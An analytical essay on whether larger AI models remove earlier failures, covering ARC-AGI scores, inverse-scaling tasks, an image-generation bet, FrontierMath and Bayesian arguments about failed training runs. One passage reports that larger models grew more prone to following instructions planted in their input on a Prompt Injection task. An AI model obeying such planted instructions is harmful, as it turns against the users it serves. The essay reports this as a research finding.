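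Amodei concedes that people learn from far less data than models do. In 2023 he estimated that a person encounters hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, while a model trains on hundreds of billions to trillions. He compared the puzzle to the Michelson-Morley experiment, which is an awkward comparison for a defender of scaling because physicists resolved that puzzle by abandoning the ether. He thinks the gap probably doesn't matter, since pretraining may do for models some of what evolution did for people, and trained models learn quickly from what is in their prompt. Patel asked why companies build environments to teach models particular office programs if models can already learn on the fly. Amodei answered only that the aim was generalization.

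Researchers could settle part of this by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 pieces of software, keeping total training equal, and testing them all on software that none had used. If scores on the unfamiliar software rise steadily with the number of pieces used in training, Amodei is right about what the environments do. If the models improve only on the software used in training, the developers are building in skills one by one, and Sutton's lesson counts against them. Neither result would show whether another learning algorithm could do the same with a thousandth of the data, which is the larger part of the objection.

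### ARC-AGI

The best test case for a change of method is ARC (now ARC-AGI-1), a set of puzzles. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced it in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing old ones helps little.

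Base models (those without reasoning training) barely improved on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Chollet reported that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. GPT-4.5 reached about 10%. In a 2025 talk, Chollet said base models had grown about 50,000-fold over the period. Scores therefore rose by roughly two percentage points for each tenfold increase.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much test-time compute, it scored 87.5%. At two points per tenfold increase, base models would have needed about 31 further tenfold increases to match the lower score. Nobody should take that figure literally, because one wrong cell spoils an answer, so scores could still have jumped. But it gives an idea of how poor a remedy pretraining had been. The extra test-time compute was worth about five points per tenfold increase, so most of o3's lead over the base models did not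 come from that either. (OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, which makes the comparison less clean.)

Chollet read the result as a change of method. He wrote that nobody could have got it by giving GPT-4 more compute, and guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning to solve each new puzzle. He didn't regard o3 as general intelligence, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. To a scaling advocate, the result was further scaling. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed o3's strength to scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1. Both descriptions can be true, and the dispute is over whether a developer could have got the result without the new method or without the extra scale.

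Chollet's later version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026. It uses small interactive games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ARC Prize had scored at 98% on the original grids, got 0.37% in the preview version that the organization tested. ARC Prize's reports give these top scores on its own standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game:

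| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Models had nearly mastered the grids but failed at almost all of the games, as we would expect on Chollet's reading. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who design a new test tend to choose things that current models can't do. The rise to 62.7% within six months favours the scaling advocate, at least against anyone who thought the games were out of reach for this kind of system. But these models come from two companies and differ in more than compute, so we can't tell from the table what caused the rise.

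GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, according to ARC Prize's September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That harness uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context. The same model got both scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference can't be credited to more parameters, data or training. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize treats the lower score, 62.7%, as the figure to compare with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is generally intelligent.

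A few experiments would help separate the two readings:

| Experiment | Result if scale did most of the work | Result if the method did most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same reinforcement learning to a small and a large base model | Only the large one improves much | Both improve a great deal |
| Keep the method fixed, multiply the compute, and test on a new kind of puzzle | Scores rise steadily | Scores stay low until developers change the method |
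| Put an older model into OpenAI's harness | It gains little | It gains about as much as Astra |

The second experiment matters most for general intelligence. A developer who knows what the test looks like can always adapt the training to it, so the new puzzles should stay secret until training ends.

### When a wider meaning helps

Chinchilla shows how a theory of scaling can change and remain falsifiable. Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the old advice on model size with a formula that the comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher could have refuted.

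The move to reinforcement learning partly meets this standard. Amodei had described the possible fault and its remedy beforehand, and o3's jump was a success that many rival views gave no reason to expect. But few advocates recorded the failure of the narrower claim that pretraining alone would be enough, and the published curves cover only particular tests. Harnesses, the software around a model, fall further short of the standard. They can be excellent products, but if "scale" includes whatever engineers add to raise a score, then "scaling works" means only that engineers can raise scores.

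A useful test of the wider claim is whether its defenders have dropped an old prediction and made a new one with numbers. A defender of the current recipe could predict, for instance, that ten times as much reinforcement learning will raise the score on a secret set of new games from 30% to at least 50%, with the base model, training environments and harness all unchanged. If the score stops at 35% and the developers then reach 60% by adding a better memory system, they have built a better game player, but the prediction has still failed.

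## How often have larger models removed the failure?

Much of the appeal of the "not enough scale yet" reply comes from past cases where a later model succeeded at something an earlier one had failed at. Such a case is evidence that size made the difference only if the developers kept the rest of the recipe the same, and they rarely do.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The cleanest comparisons use families of models that a developer trained in the same way at several sizes. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models in such families do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how entrants tested their tasks on GPT-3 models. The organizers then ran the tasks on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one family. Of 99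 submissions, eleven won prizes, all in the lowest of three classes. Paid workers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the questions they checked, so the tasks were easy for people.

One task, Memo Trap, asks for a version of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely to write "fonder" because they have memorised the saying better. Another, NeQA, inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. Small models score near chance, while larger ones pick the answer that would be right without the "not". *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same error on a standard exam question about where heat doesn't flow.

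If a larger model fails because it has learned an easier, wrong task, a still larger one might learn the right task. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested this on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which took about 4.5 times as much compute as any model in the contest. They used the contest's own prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ten of the tasks, with the model's size in billions of parameters (B):

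| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA: answer a question with "not" added | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 89.0 |
| Memo Trap: end a famous saying differently | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| Pattern Match Suppression: break a pattern when told to | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 52.2 |
| Into the Unknown: choose the fact that would help answer a question | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 83.4 |
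| Modus Tollens: recognize a valid argument | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 99.99 |
| Redefine: use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 71.4 |
| Sig Figs: round to significant figures | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 32.5 |
| Hindsight Neglect: judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 97.1 |
| Resisting Correction: copy a sentence, mistakes included | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.1 |
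| Repetitive Algebra: solve an equation after misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 64.5 |

The eleventh task, Prompt Injection, tests whether a model ignores an instruction planted in its input. It is scored by loss, so lower is better, and the four models scored 0.3, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.7.

Wei and colleagues count six of the eleven tasks as U-shaped, meaning that scores fall and then recover as models grow. One task improved throughout, and four still showed inverse scaling: Pattern Match Suppression, Into the Unknown, Redefine and Prompt Injection. The "U-shaped" label is generous because it includes partial recoveries. The largest model beat the smallest on only three of the eleven tasks.

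But the smallest model is a poor baseline. Google trained it on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion, so it differs from them in data as well as size. Its perfect score on Modus Tollens also means little, because the right answer to every question in that task is "Yes".

The 8-billion and 540-billion-parameter models were trained on the same amount of text, so comparing them avoids the difference in data. The larger model did clearly better on six tasks, worse on three and about equally well on two. One of the three declines, on NeQA, was only 19 questions out of 300. This is evidence that size alone can remove failures, and it is stronger because the contest had selected these tasks for getting worse with size. But the larger model still did badly on some of the tasks where it improved. On Memo Trap, it scored 40%, while guessing would give 50%.

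Prompting often helped more than size. Adding one solved example changed the scaling on all four inverse tasks to U-shaped or flat. Chain of thought more than doubled the largest model's score on NeQA, though it lowered the scores on Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra. Size still mattered, since the smallest model reached only 53.7% on NeQA with the same prompt. A person also had to write a worked example for each task, which shows the model what task to do.

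Improvement with size can also turn into decline, so gains among small models do not guarantee further gains among large ones. McKenzie and colleagues found that models got better at the Prompt Injection task up to about $10^{21}$ training operations and then got worse, as they became better at following instructions, including the planted ones.

GPT-4 later scored nearly perfectly on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, and did well on Into the Unknown, which had still shown inverse scaling on PaLM. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 answered every question correctly. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues had no information about how GPT-4 was built, so neither its successes nor its failure can be attributed to size.

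Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested reasoning models on the contest's tasks, varying how long the models reasoned instead of how large they were. They found little inverse scaling, but made new tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model must say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and the prompt includes irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

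### How common is inverse scaling on ordinary tests?

The contest was a search for bad cases, so its results can't show how common they are. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues counted them on standard tests in *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), using 19 openly available models that answer questions about images. They made 10,434 comparisons, each between a smaller and a larger model of the same family on one type of question. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of them, and the smaller model led by at least five questions in 375, or 3.6%. When they compared only the smallest and largest models in each family, the smallest led by at least five questions in 9 of 666 comparisons, or 1.4%. For language models, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports inverse scaling on 7.7% of benchmark problems.

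These figures favour the defender of scaling, since the larger model usually does better and the smaller one rarely does when the gap in size is wide. But Saxena and colleagues warn that models with the same family name can differ in training data, post-training and the component that processes images. They call for a study that trains several sizes with a single published recipe.

It isn't always clear which model is larger, either. In one of the most lopsided results, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3-VL family solved 84% of a set of jigsaw puzzles, while a 30-billion-parameter one solved 60%. The second is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Excluding all mixture-of-experts models still leaves 193 cases, so they aren't the whole explanation.

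Saxena and colleagues also left out closed models, because their developers don't publish their sizes. People argue most about these models, and the best-known success story involves one of them.

### A bet on five pictures

In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew attractive pictures but often mixed up who was holding or wearing what. When the prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick could end up on the astronaut. That June, the blogger Scott Alexander predicted in *My Bet* that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 "which is a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", and that it would solve all these problems.

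A commenter called Vitor thought that really solving them might be as hard as building general intelligence. He and Alexander bet $100 on five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail. Gwern agreed to settle any disagreement.

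| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | 2 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 5 of 5 |

The second score was disputed. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander gave Imagen three passes and claimed he had won the bet. Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI models, showed the images to ten raters, and only the picture of a cat in a top hat clearly passed. The raters didn't think the farmer looked like a farmer, and half rejected the best llama image. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. The final result was clear, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

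The bet was easier to win than it looks. Suppose each prompt has four details, and a model independently gets each one right half the time. One image in 16 is then fully correct, so ten attempts give a 48% chance of at least one good image. Such a model would have about a 45% chance of winning the bet. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o succeeded on all five prompts at the first try. The hypothetical model would do that about one time in a million, so GPT-4o was far better than that model at combining details.

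### What changed between DALL-E 2 and GPT-4o?

Alexander could win the bet even if he was wrong about what would fix the problem, because its terms didn't mention model size. His forecast, which did mention size, failed. DALL-E 3 arrived on time and passed two prompts.

OpenAI's own documents point to causes other than size. DALL-E 2 compressed the prompt into a numerical summary and generated the picture from that. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 paper, published two months before the bet, reported that the system was worse than GLIDE, an earlier model without the summary step, at attaching properties to the right objects. The researchers suspected that the summary did not record which property belonged to which object. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI trained on more detailed captions, most of them written by a model, and credited these with making the system follow prompts better.

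GPT-4o changed the design again. OpenAI's March 2025 addendum to the GPT-4o system card describes the new image generator as autoregressive, so it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. The generator is also part of the same model that reads the prompt. OpenAI hasn't said how large GPT-4o is. It may well be far larger than DALL-E 2, and its size may have helped, but the new design also removed the step that OpenAI's researchers had blamed for the mistakes.

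The outcome of the bet therefore refutes Vitor's suggestion that only something close to general intelligence could draw these pictures, but it doesn't support the claim in Alexander's title, "AI Size Solves Flubs".

### Were the prompts in the training data?

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. He pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have been in the training data, and developers could have made extra examples like them. Within an hour, he had found half a dozen new failures. When he asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, GPT-4o got the picture wrong four times in a row. He predicted that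 such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander answered that it was trivial to show GPT-4o succeeding on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus had found one himself, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Alexander said his post had already dealt with the other objections. It included a harder prompt of his own that GPT-4o failed, with a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key. He compared this failure to that of a person who hears a long list once and can't keep all of it in mind.

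The two writers' evidence is compatible. GPT-4o apparently succeeded on new prompts that were as hard as the published ones, which suggests it hadn't just learned those. But it failed on the fox and the stage, so it could probably handle more details than DALL-E 2 but still had a limit. Somebody could check this by writing new prompts with two, four, six and eight details each and plotting the success rate. That would also give "mastery" a definite meaning, which neither writer supplied.

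(Vitor conceded too, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms and announced results without consulting him. Alexander apologized.)

### Gwern's forecasts of 2022

A single bet can succeed by luck, so a list of forecasts is better evidence. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern forecast the next two years, and he later added verdicts in brackets. An outside evaluation followed in October 2024, but the verdicts here are his own unless stated otherwise.

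He predicted the general direction well. He expected large gains from "inner monologue", an early name for having a model reason in words, and in 2025 he wrote that these gains had still not run out. He expected someone to generate music eventually, and the companies Suno and Udio did. He also guessed that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement.

He says his most important mistake was predicting that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. They rushed to do so in response to ChatGPT. He also expected no major progress in self-driving cars. He doesn't say whether that forecast was right, but Waymo was selling driverless taxi rides in Phoenix and San Francisco by 2024.

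Two of the forecasts are directly about model size. People can fool image-recognition models by altering a picture in ways a human wouldn't notice, and Gwern expected the largest models to overcome this without further special research. This is the "not enough scale yet" reply stated as a prediction. In 2025 he judged it "not yet proven", partly because researchers had turned to smaller models and stopped pursuing the question.

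He also predicted that parameter counts would stop growing. After the Chinchilla results, he thought PaLM's 540 billion parameters would remain the record for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The largest dense model that Meta released openly in 2024 had 405 billion, which is consistent with his prediction, but the sizes of the leading closed models are secret. If he was right, the failures that have disappeared since 2022 must have been removed by more training text, mixture-of-experts designs or better methods, rather than by extra parameters in dense models.

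### FrontierMath

Recent failures have disappeared even faster. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest level is Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the 50 original Tier 4 problems when Epoch introduced them in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

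The scores of 5% and 97.6% aren't strictly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems across all tiers. The corrections alone may have raised scores, but they couldn't account for most of the rise.

Nobody can say how much of the rise came from scale, however scale is defined. The developers have not published the training compute of the closed models involved, so the scores can't be plotted against it. Defenders who credit scale and critics who credit new training methods are both guessing how much each contributed.

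### What can the record support?

If today's best model can't draw a certain picture or solve a certain kind of problem, the record makes it reasonable to bet that some model will manage it within a few years, for whatever reason. But a company deciding whether to train its present recipe at ten times the size needs to know why such failures go away, and DALL-E 2 and FrontierMath are of little use for that question. The PaLM results are more relevant, though the models are old and the tasks unusual.

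Even the forecast about time is less certain than the famous examples suggest, because people choose those examples from the older model's failures. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a large set of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a critic publishes 100 questions that the first model got wrong, the second will get about 80 of them right and will seem to have fixed four fifths of the first model's failures. It will also miss about a fifth of the questions that the first model got right, but nobody collected those. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it always favours the newer model. Alexander's retests had this bias because they tried GPT-3 only on old GPT-2 failures.

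Saxena and colleagues count both the failures that a larger model fixes and the new ones it introduces. On the jigsaw puzzles, the larger Qwen model solved 9 that the smaller one had missed, but missed 45 that the smaller one had solved. Retesting only the smaller model's failures would have shown the 9 improvements without revealing the 45 new failures.

Publicity adds to the bias because a failure that disappears makes a good story about a mistaken critic, while one that persists, as Memo Trap did with GPT-4, seldom gets a second article. Critics and the designers of new tests are selective too, but their choices make progress seem slower than it is. A fairer count would start from a random sample of the failures reported by some date. Researchers would write new questions to test for each failure, give them to a larger model built to the same recipe, and count both the failures it had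 lost and those it had gained.

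## How much should each failed run lower confidence?

When a believer answers a failed run by pointing to the next one, scaling becomes a search in which laboratories try one size after another, and so far none has been enough. A failed run cannot refute the claim that some size is sufficient, but it can make the claim less probable. How much less depends on which size the believer expected to be enough.

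### The letter in the desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied how people reason about searches like this. In their main problem, you are looking for a letter that your assistant has an 80% chance of having put in your desk. The desk has eight drawers, and the letter is equally likely to be in any of them. You open the drawers one by one and have found nothing so far. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk at all, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

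In an easier version of the problem, the desk has ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter is certainly in one of the ten. The chance that it is in an unlocked drawer is eight in ten. If you open four drawers and find them empty, four unlocked drawers and two locked ones remain, so that chance falls to four in six, or 67%. The chance that the letter is in the next drawer you open rises from one in ten to one in six.

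Now suppose someone gives 80% to there being a sufficient scale within the next eight tenfold increases in training compute, each equally likely to be the one. The locked drawers stand for everything else, including a sufficient scale further away and no sufficient scale at all. After $k$ failures, confidence in the claim is

$$\frac{0.8\,(1-k/8)}{1-0.1k}$$

and the chance that the next increase succeeds is $0.1/(1-0.1k)$.

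| Failed increases | Confidence in the claim | Chance that the next increase succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | 0% | |

So after a failed run, it can be reasonable to become more hopeful about the next run and more doubtful about the claim itself. A defender who stresses the hope and a critic who stresses the doubt may both be reading the evidence correctly.

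Falk and colleagues gave 61 students versions of the desk problem and a similar one about waiting for a bus. Only 12 realized that the overall chance falls while the chance for the next drawer rises, and none calculated the right figures. In about two thirds of the answers, students kept one of these probabilities fixed. Some left the overall chance at 80% no matter how many drawers were empty. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others took off ten points for every empty drawer, which gives 40% after four and 10% after seven, instead of the correct 67% and 33%.

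The locked drawers helped. A third of the students in one survey solved that version. In a larger survey, 44% got the overall chance right and 67% got the chance for the next drawer right. But none of the 163 people in these two surveys then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure.

Both mistakes have counterparts in arguments about scaling. A believer may ignore failures, and a critic may subtract a fixed amount of confidence for each one, which is too much. Falk and colleagues also discuss the story in which Sherlock Holmes deduces that one of six busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. Because he is certain of this, five empty busts only convince him that the pearl is in the sixth. If someone is equally certain about scaling, no failure before the last size on the list will lower their confidence.

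### What leaving out the bound protects

Suppose the believer spreads the same 80% over 100 tenfold increases instead of eight. Eight failures, which would have reduced confidence in the bounded claim to zero, now lower it only from 80% to about 79%.

This protection has a price. If confidence is $c$ and the chance that the next run succeeds is $s$, a failure lowers confidence by

$$\frac{s\,(1-c)}{1-s}$$

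When $s$ is tiny, a failed run lowers confidence very little. But with 100 increases in scale to search, the next one has less than a 1% chance of success, which is a poor reason to pay for it. A defender therefore can't consistently tell investors that the next run will probably work and tell critics that its failure would mean almost nothing.

A believer can lower their confidence after each failed run without setting a limit on how much scale might be needed. Suppose that, if the claim is true, each further increase in scale has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding, however many have already failed. The formula for updating confidence is then the same as the one Falk and colleagues give for an absent-minded searcher who forgets which drawers she has opened.

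| Where the believer expects success | Confidence after 0, 4 and 8 failures | Chance for the next increase after 0, 4 and 8 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Within eight increases | 80%, 67%, 0% | 10%, 17%, none left |
| Within 100 increases | 80%, 79%, 79% | 0.8%, 0.8%, 0.9% |
| No limit, one chance in eight each time | 80%, 70%, 58% | 10%, 9%, 7% |

In the last row, both figures fall. Confidence that the next run will succeed rises only if each failure rules out part of a limited list of possibilities, so a defender who sets no limit isn't entitled to say that success must be getting closer.

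Repeated failures can remove most of someone's confidence that some scale is sufficient, even if the claim sets no upper limit. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that a sufficient scale lies within the next eight increases, a 5% chance that it lies further away, and a 15% chance that no scale is sufficient. Their confidence that some scale is sufficient starts at 85%. Eight failures rule out the first possibility, leaving only the 5% and the 15%, so their confidence falls to 5 out of 20, or 25%.

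Failures count mainly against people who expected success soon. Muehlhauser and Salamon made a similar point about AI in general in 2012, after 56 years without human-level machines. If each year had brought a 10% chance of success, the chance of waiting that long would have been only 0.3%. The wait was strong evidence against AI arriving within a year, but it hardly helped distinguish an arrival in 200 years from one in two million.

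### When a run misses an ability that is there

These figures assume that a large enough model will show the ability when tested. Falk and colleagues mention a searcher who may overlook the letter even in the right drawer. If the searcher misses it 30% of the time, then after one look in each of the eight drawers there is still a 55% chance that it is in the desk.

Scaling differs from the desk example because any size above the sufficient one should also be sufficient, so an ability missed in one test can still be found at the next size. If each test has an independent 30% chance of missing the ability, confidence after eight failures is 18%. If there is instead a 30% chance that every run shares one fault that hides the ability, such as an unsuitable tokenizer, confidence is 55%. Blaming a shared fault therefore preserves much more confidence in the claim than blaming eight separate bugs.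 A shared fault is also easier to check, since fixing it in any large enough model should reveal the ability.

### What does halving the loss cost?

How long the list of sizes can reasonably be depends on what each increase buys and what it costs. On the GPT-3 curve, loss is proportional to $C^{-0.048}$, so the compute must grow by

$$2^{1/0.048} \approx 1.9\text{ million}$$

to halve the loss. That is a little over six tenfold increases. If compute grows fourfold a year, it takes about ten years.

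The philosopher Toby Ord calls the contrast between this compute requirement and the industry's enthusiasm the scaling paradox. His essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) uses the slightly larger exponent of 0.050 from 2020. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow that fast. Ord concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of poor but predictable scaling.

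Better algorithms don't obviously change this. Ord cites an estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but he argues that this lowers the starting amount of compute without making the curve steeper. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes that changes to the architecture or the data alter a scaling law's coefficients but not its exponents, which would explain why. If so, a better architecture or dataset reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, and the next halving still takes the same multiple of compute as before.

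The usual reply is that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability, or, as *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts it, "the last bits are deepest". Gwern's example is a model that guesses "he" or "she" at random after a woman's name. Any reader would notice a wrong pronoun, yet always choosing the right one would improve the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. He compares this to human decisions, since people manage nearly all their daily actions equally well but can ruin their lives with one bad choice.

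GPT-3 supports the reply more strongly than Gwern realized. He wrote that it had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the improvement that made him believe in scaling came with a fall of only a quarter. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Both improvements were obvious to users, although GPT-4 differed in more than compute. Ord grants that the practical and financial returns may grow much faster than the technical measures, which could justify even very inefficient spending.

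Sam Altman gave his version of the reply in a February 2025 blog post, which the London Review of Books quotes. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence, which Ord would describe as needing exponentially more resources for steady gains. Without a unit of intelligence, nobody can check Altman's claim or calculate how many increases are enough.

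### Does the floor change the calculation?

Halving the loss is also an odd target if some of it is unavoidable. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, with parameters and text in the best proportion, the avoidable part falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.178}$, so halving it takes only about 50 times the compute. For Chinchilla, that would cut the avoidable loss from about 0.16 nats to 0.08, and the total loss by just 4%.

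In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply that the floor doesn't justify scaling. As a model approaches the floor, unavoidable loss makes up most of the total, so the effective exponent of the total loss shrinks towards zero. They consider exponents of 0.05 to 0.10 unsustainable in energy terms, whatever their cause.

Coveney and Succi are right that total loss falls slowly, but it includes errors that no model could avoid, such as failing to predict a coin toss in a story. Its slow fall is therefore a poor measure of how fast a model is improving at what it can learn. In an earlier paper, *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), they conceded that small errors in predicting the next word are often inconsequential and that loss is only a rough measure of success. That concession weakens their case, because expensive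 reductions in loss don't show that abilities are expensive to gain. It equally weakens the case of defenders who cite the loss curve as evidence that abilities will come.

### How many tenfold increases are left?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projects that if current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it was published. Those three tenfold increases would require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, and a fourth at the same prices would cost trillions.

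Several physical limits also apply. An earlier Epoch AI study estimated that data centre campuses using 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of $10^{28}$ to $3\times10^{29}$ operations. The Decoder reports that the same study estimated factories could make the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100s for AI training by 2030. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024) finds that the time needed to move data within and between chips starts to limit runs at about $2\times10^{28}$ operations, with a "latency wall" about a thousand times higher. Processing much more text between parameter updates might get around these limits. GPT-4, the starting point in the last column, used about $2\times10^{25}$ operations.

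| Limit | Largest run (operations) | Tenfold increases above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | $10^{28}$ to $3\times10^{29}$ | 2.7 to 4.2 |
| Data movement begins to slow training | $2\times10^{28}$ | 3.0 |
| Chips | $9\times10^{29}$ | 4.7 |
| Latency wall | $2\times10^{31}$ | 6.0 |

These are forecasts, and companies might get around some of the limits, for instance by spreading a run over several sites. But other estimates also suggest growth will be hard to sustain. Epoch AI projects that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030 and says it is not certain that power supplies can grow that much. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after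 2027–2029. A tenfold increase, which takes about 20 months at today's pace, would then take five to seven years. The supply of text is another limit.

Eight tenfold increases over GPT-4's training compute would require $2\times10^{33}$ operations, a hundred times beyond the latency wall. A hundred tenfold increases would require $2\times10^{125}$ operations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anyone who expects scaling to work only after that many increases is relying on a model that nobody will ever build.

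Gwern estimated that matching human prediction of text would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about $7\times10^{29}$ operations. This is above the estimate for one campus but just within the one for chips. He put the cost at about $10 trillion at 2020 prices, falling to about $1 billion by 2038 if efficiency kept improving at the rate he assumed. He guessed that people make half as much error as GPT-3 and assumed that the curve never flattens. Still, laboratories could conceivably test the estimate within a decade or two.

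Suppose the person who gave 80% to the next eight increases, spread evenly, can realistically see only three of them by 2030. The chance of success by then is 30%, and if all three fail, confidence in the claim should still be 71%. So even a fairly confident believer should expect to reach 2030 without success, and that wouldn't be a good reason to give up the claim. Someone who gave 80% to those three increases alone would be down to 57% after two failures and zero after three. Dated forecasts like Musk's are much closer to this three-increase position than to the eight-increase one.

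### Rising scores and flat scores

The calculation so far treats every failure alike. But a model that scores 60% when the target is 85% has failed differently from one that scores no better than its predecessor. We can measure the difference with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

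In the eight-step example, the first increase has a 7/8 chance of failing if the claim is true and is certain to fail if it is false. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 7/8, from 4:1 to 3.5:1, which lowers confidence from 80% to about 78%.

Suppose that if the claim is true, failed runs show clearly rising scores 70% of the time and flat scores 30% of the time. If the claim is false, scores may still rise for a while before levelling off, so suppose failed runs show rising scores 40% of the time and flat scores 60% of the time. The ratio is then $0.875 \times 0.7/0.4 \approx 1.53$ for a failure with rising scores and $0.875 \times 0.3/0.6 \approx 0.44$ for a failure with flat scores.

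| What the failed runs showed | Confidence after one failure | Confidence after three failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the trend | 78% | 71% |
| Rising scores | 86% | 93% |
| Flat scores | 64% | 24% |

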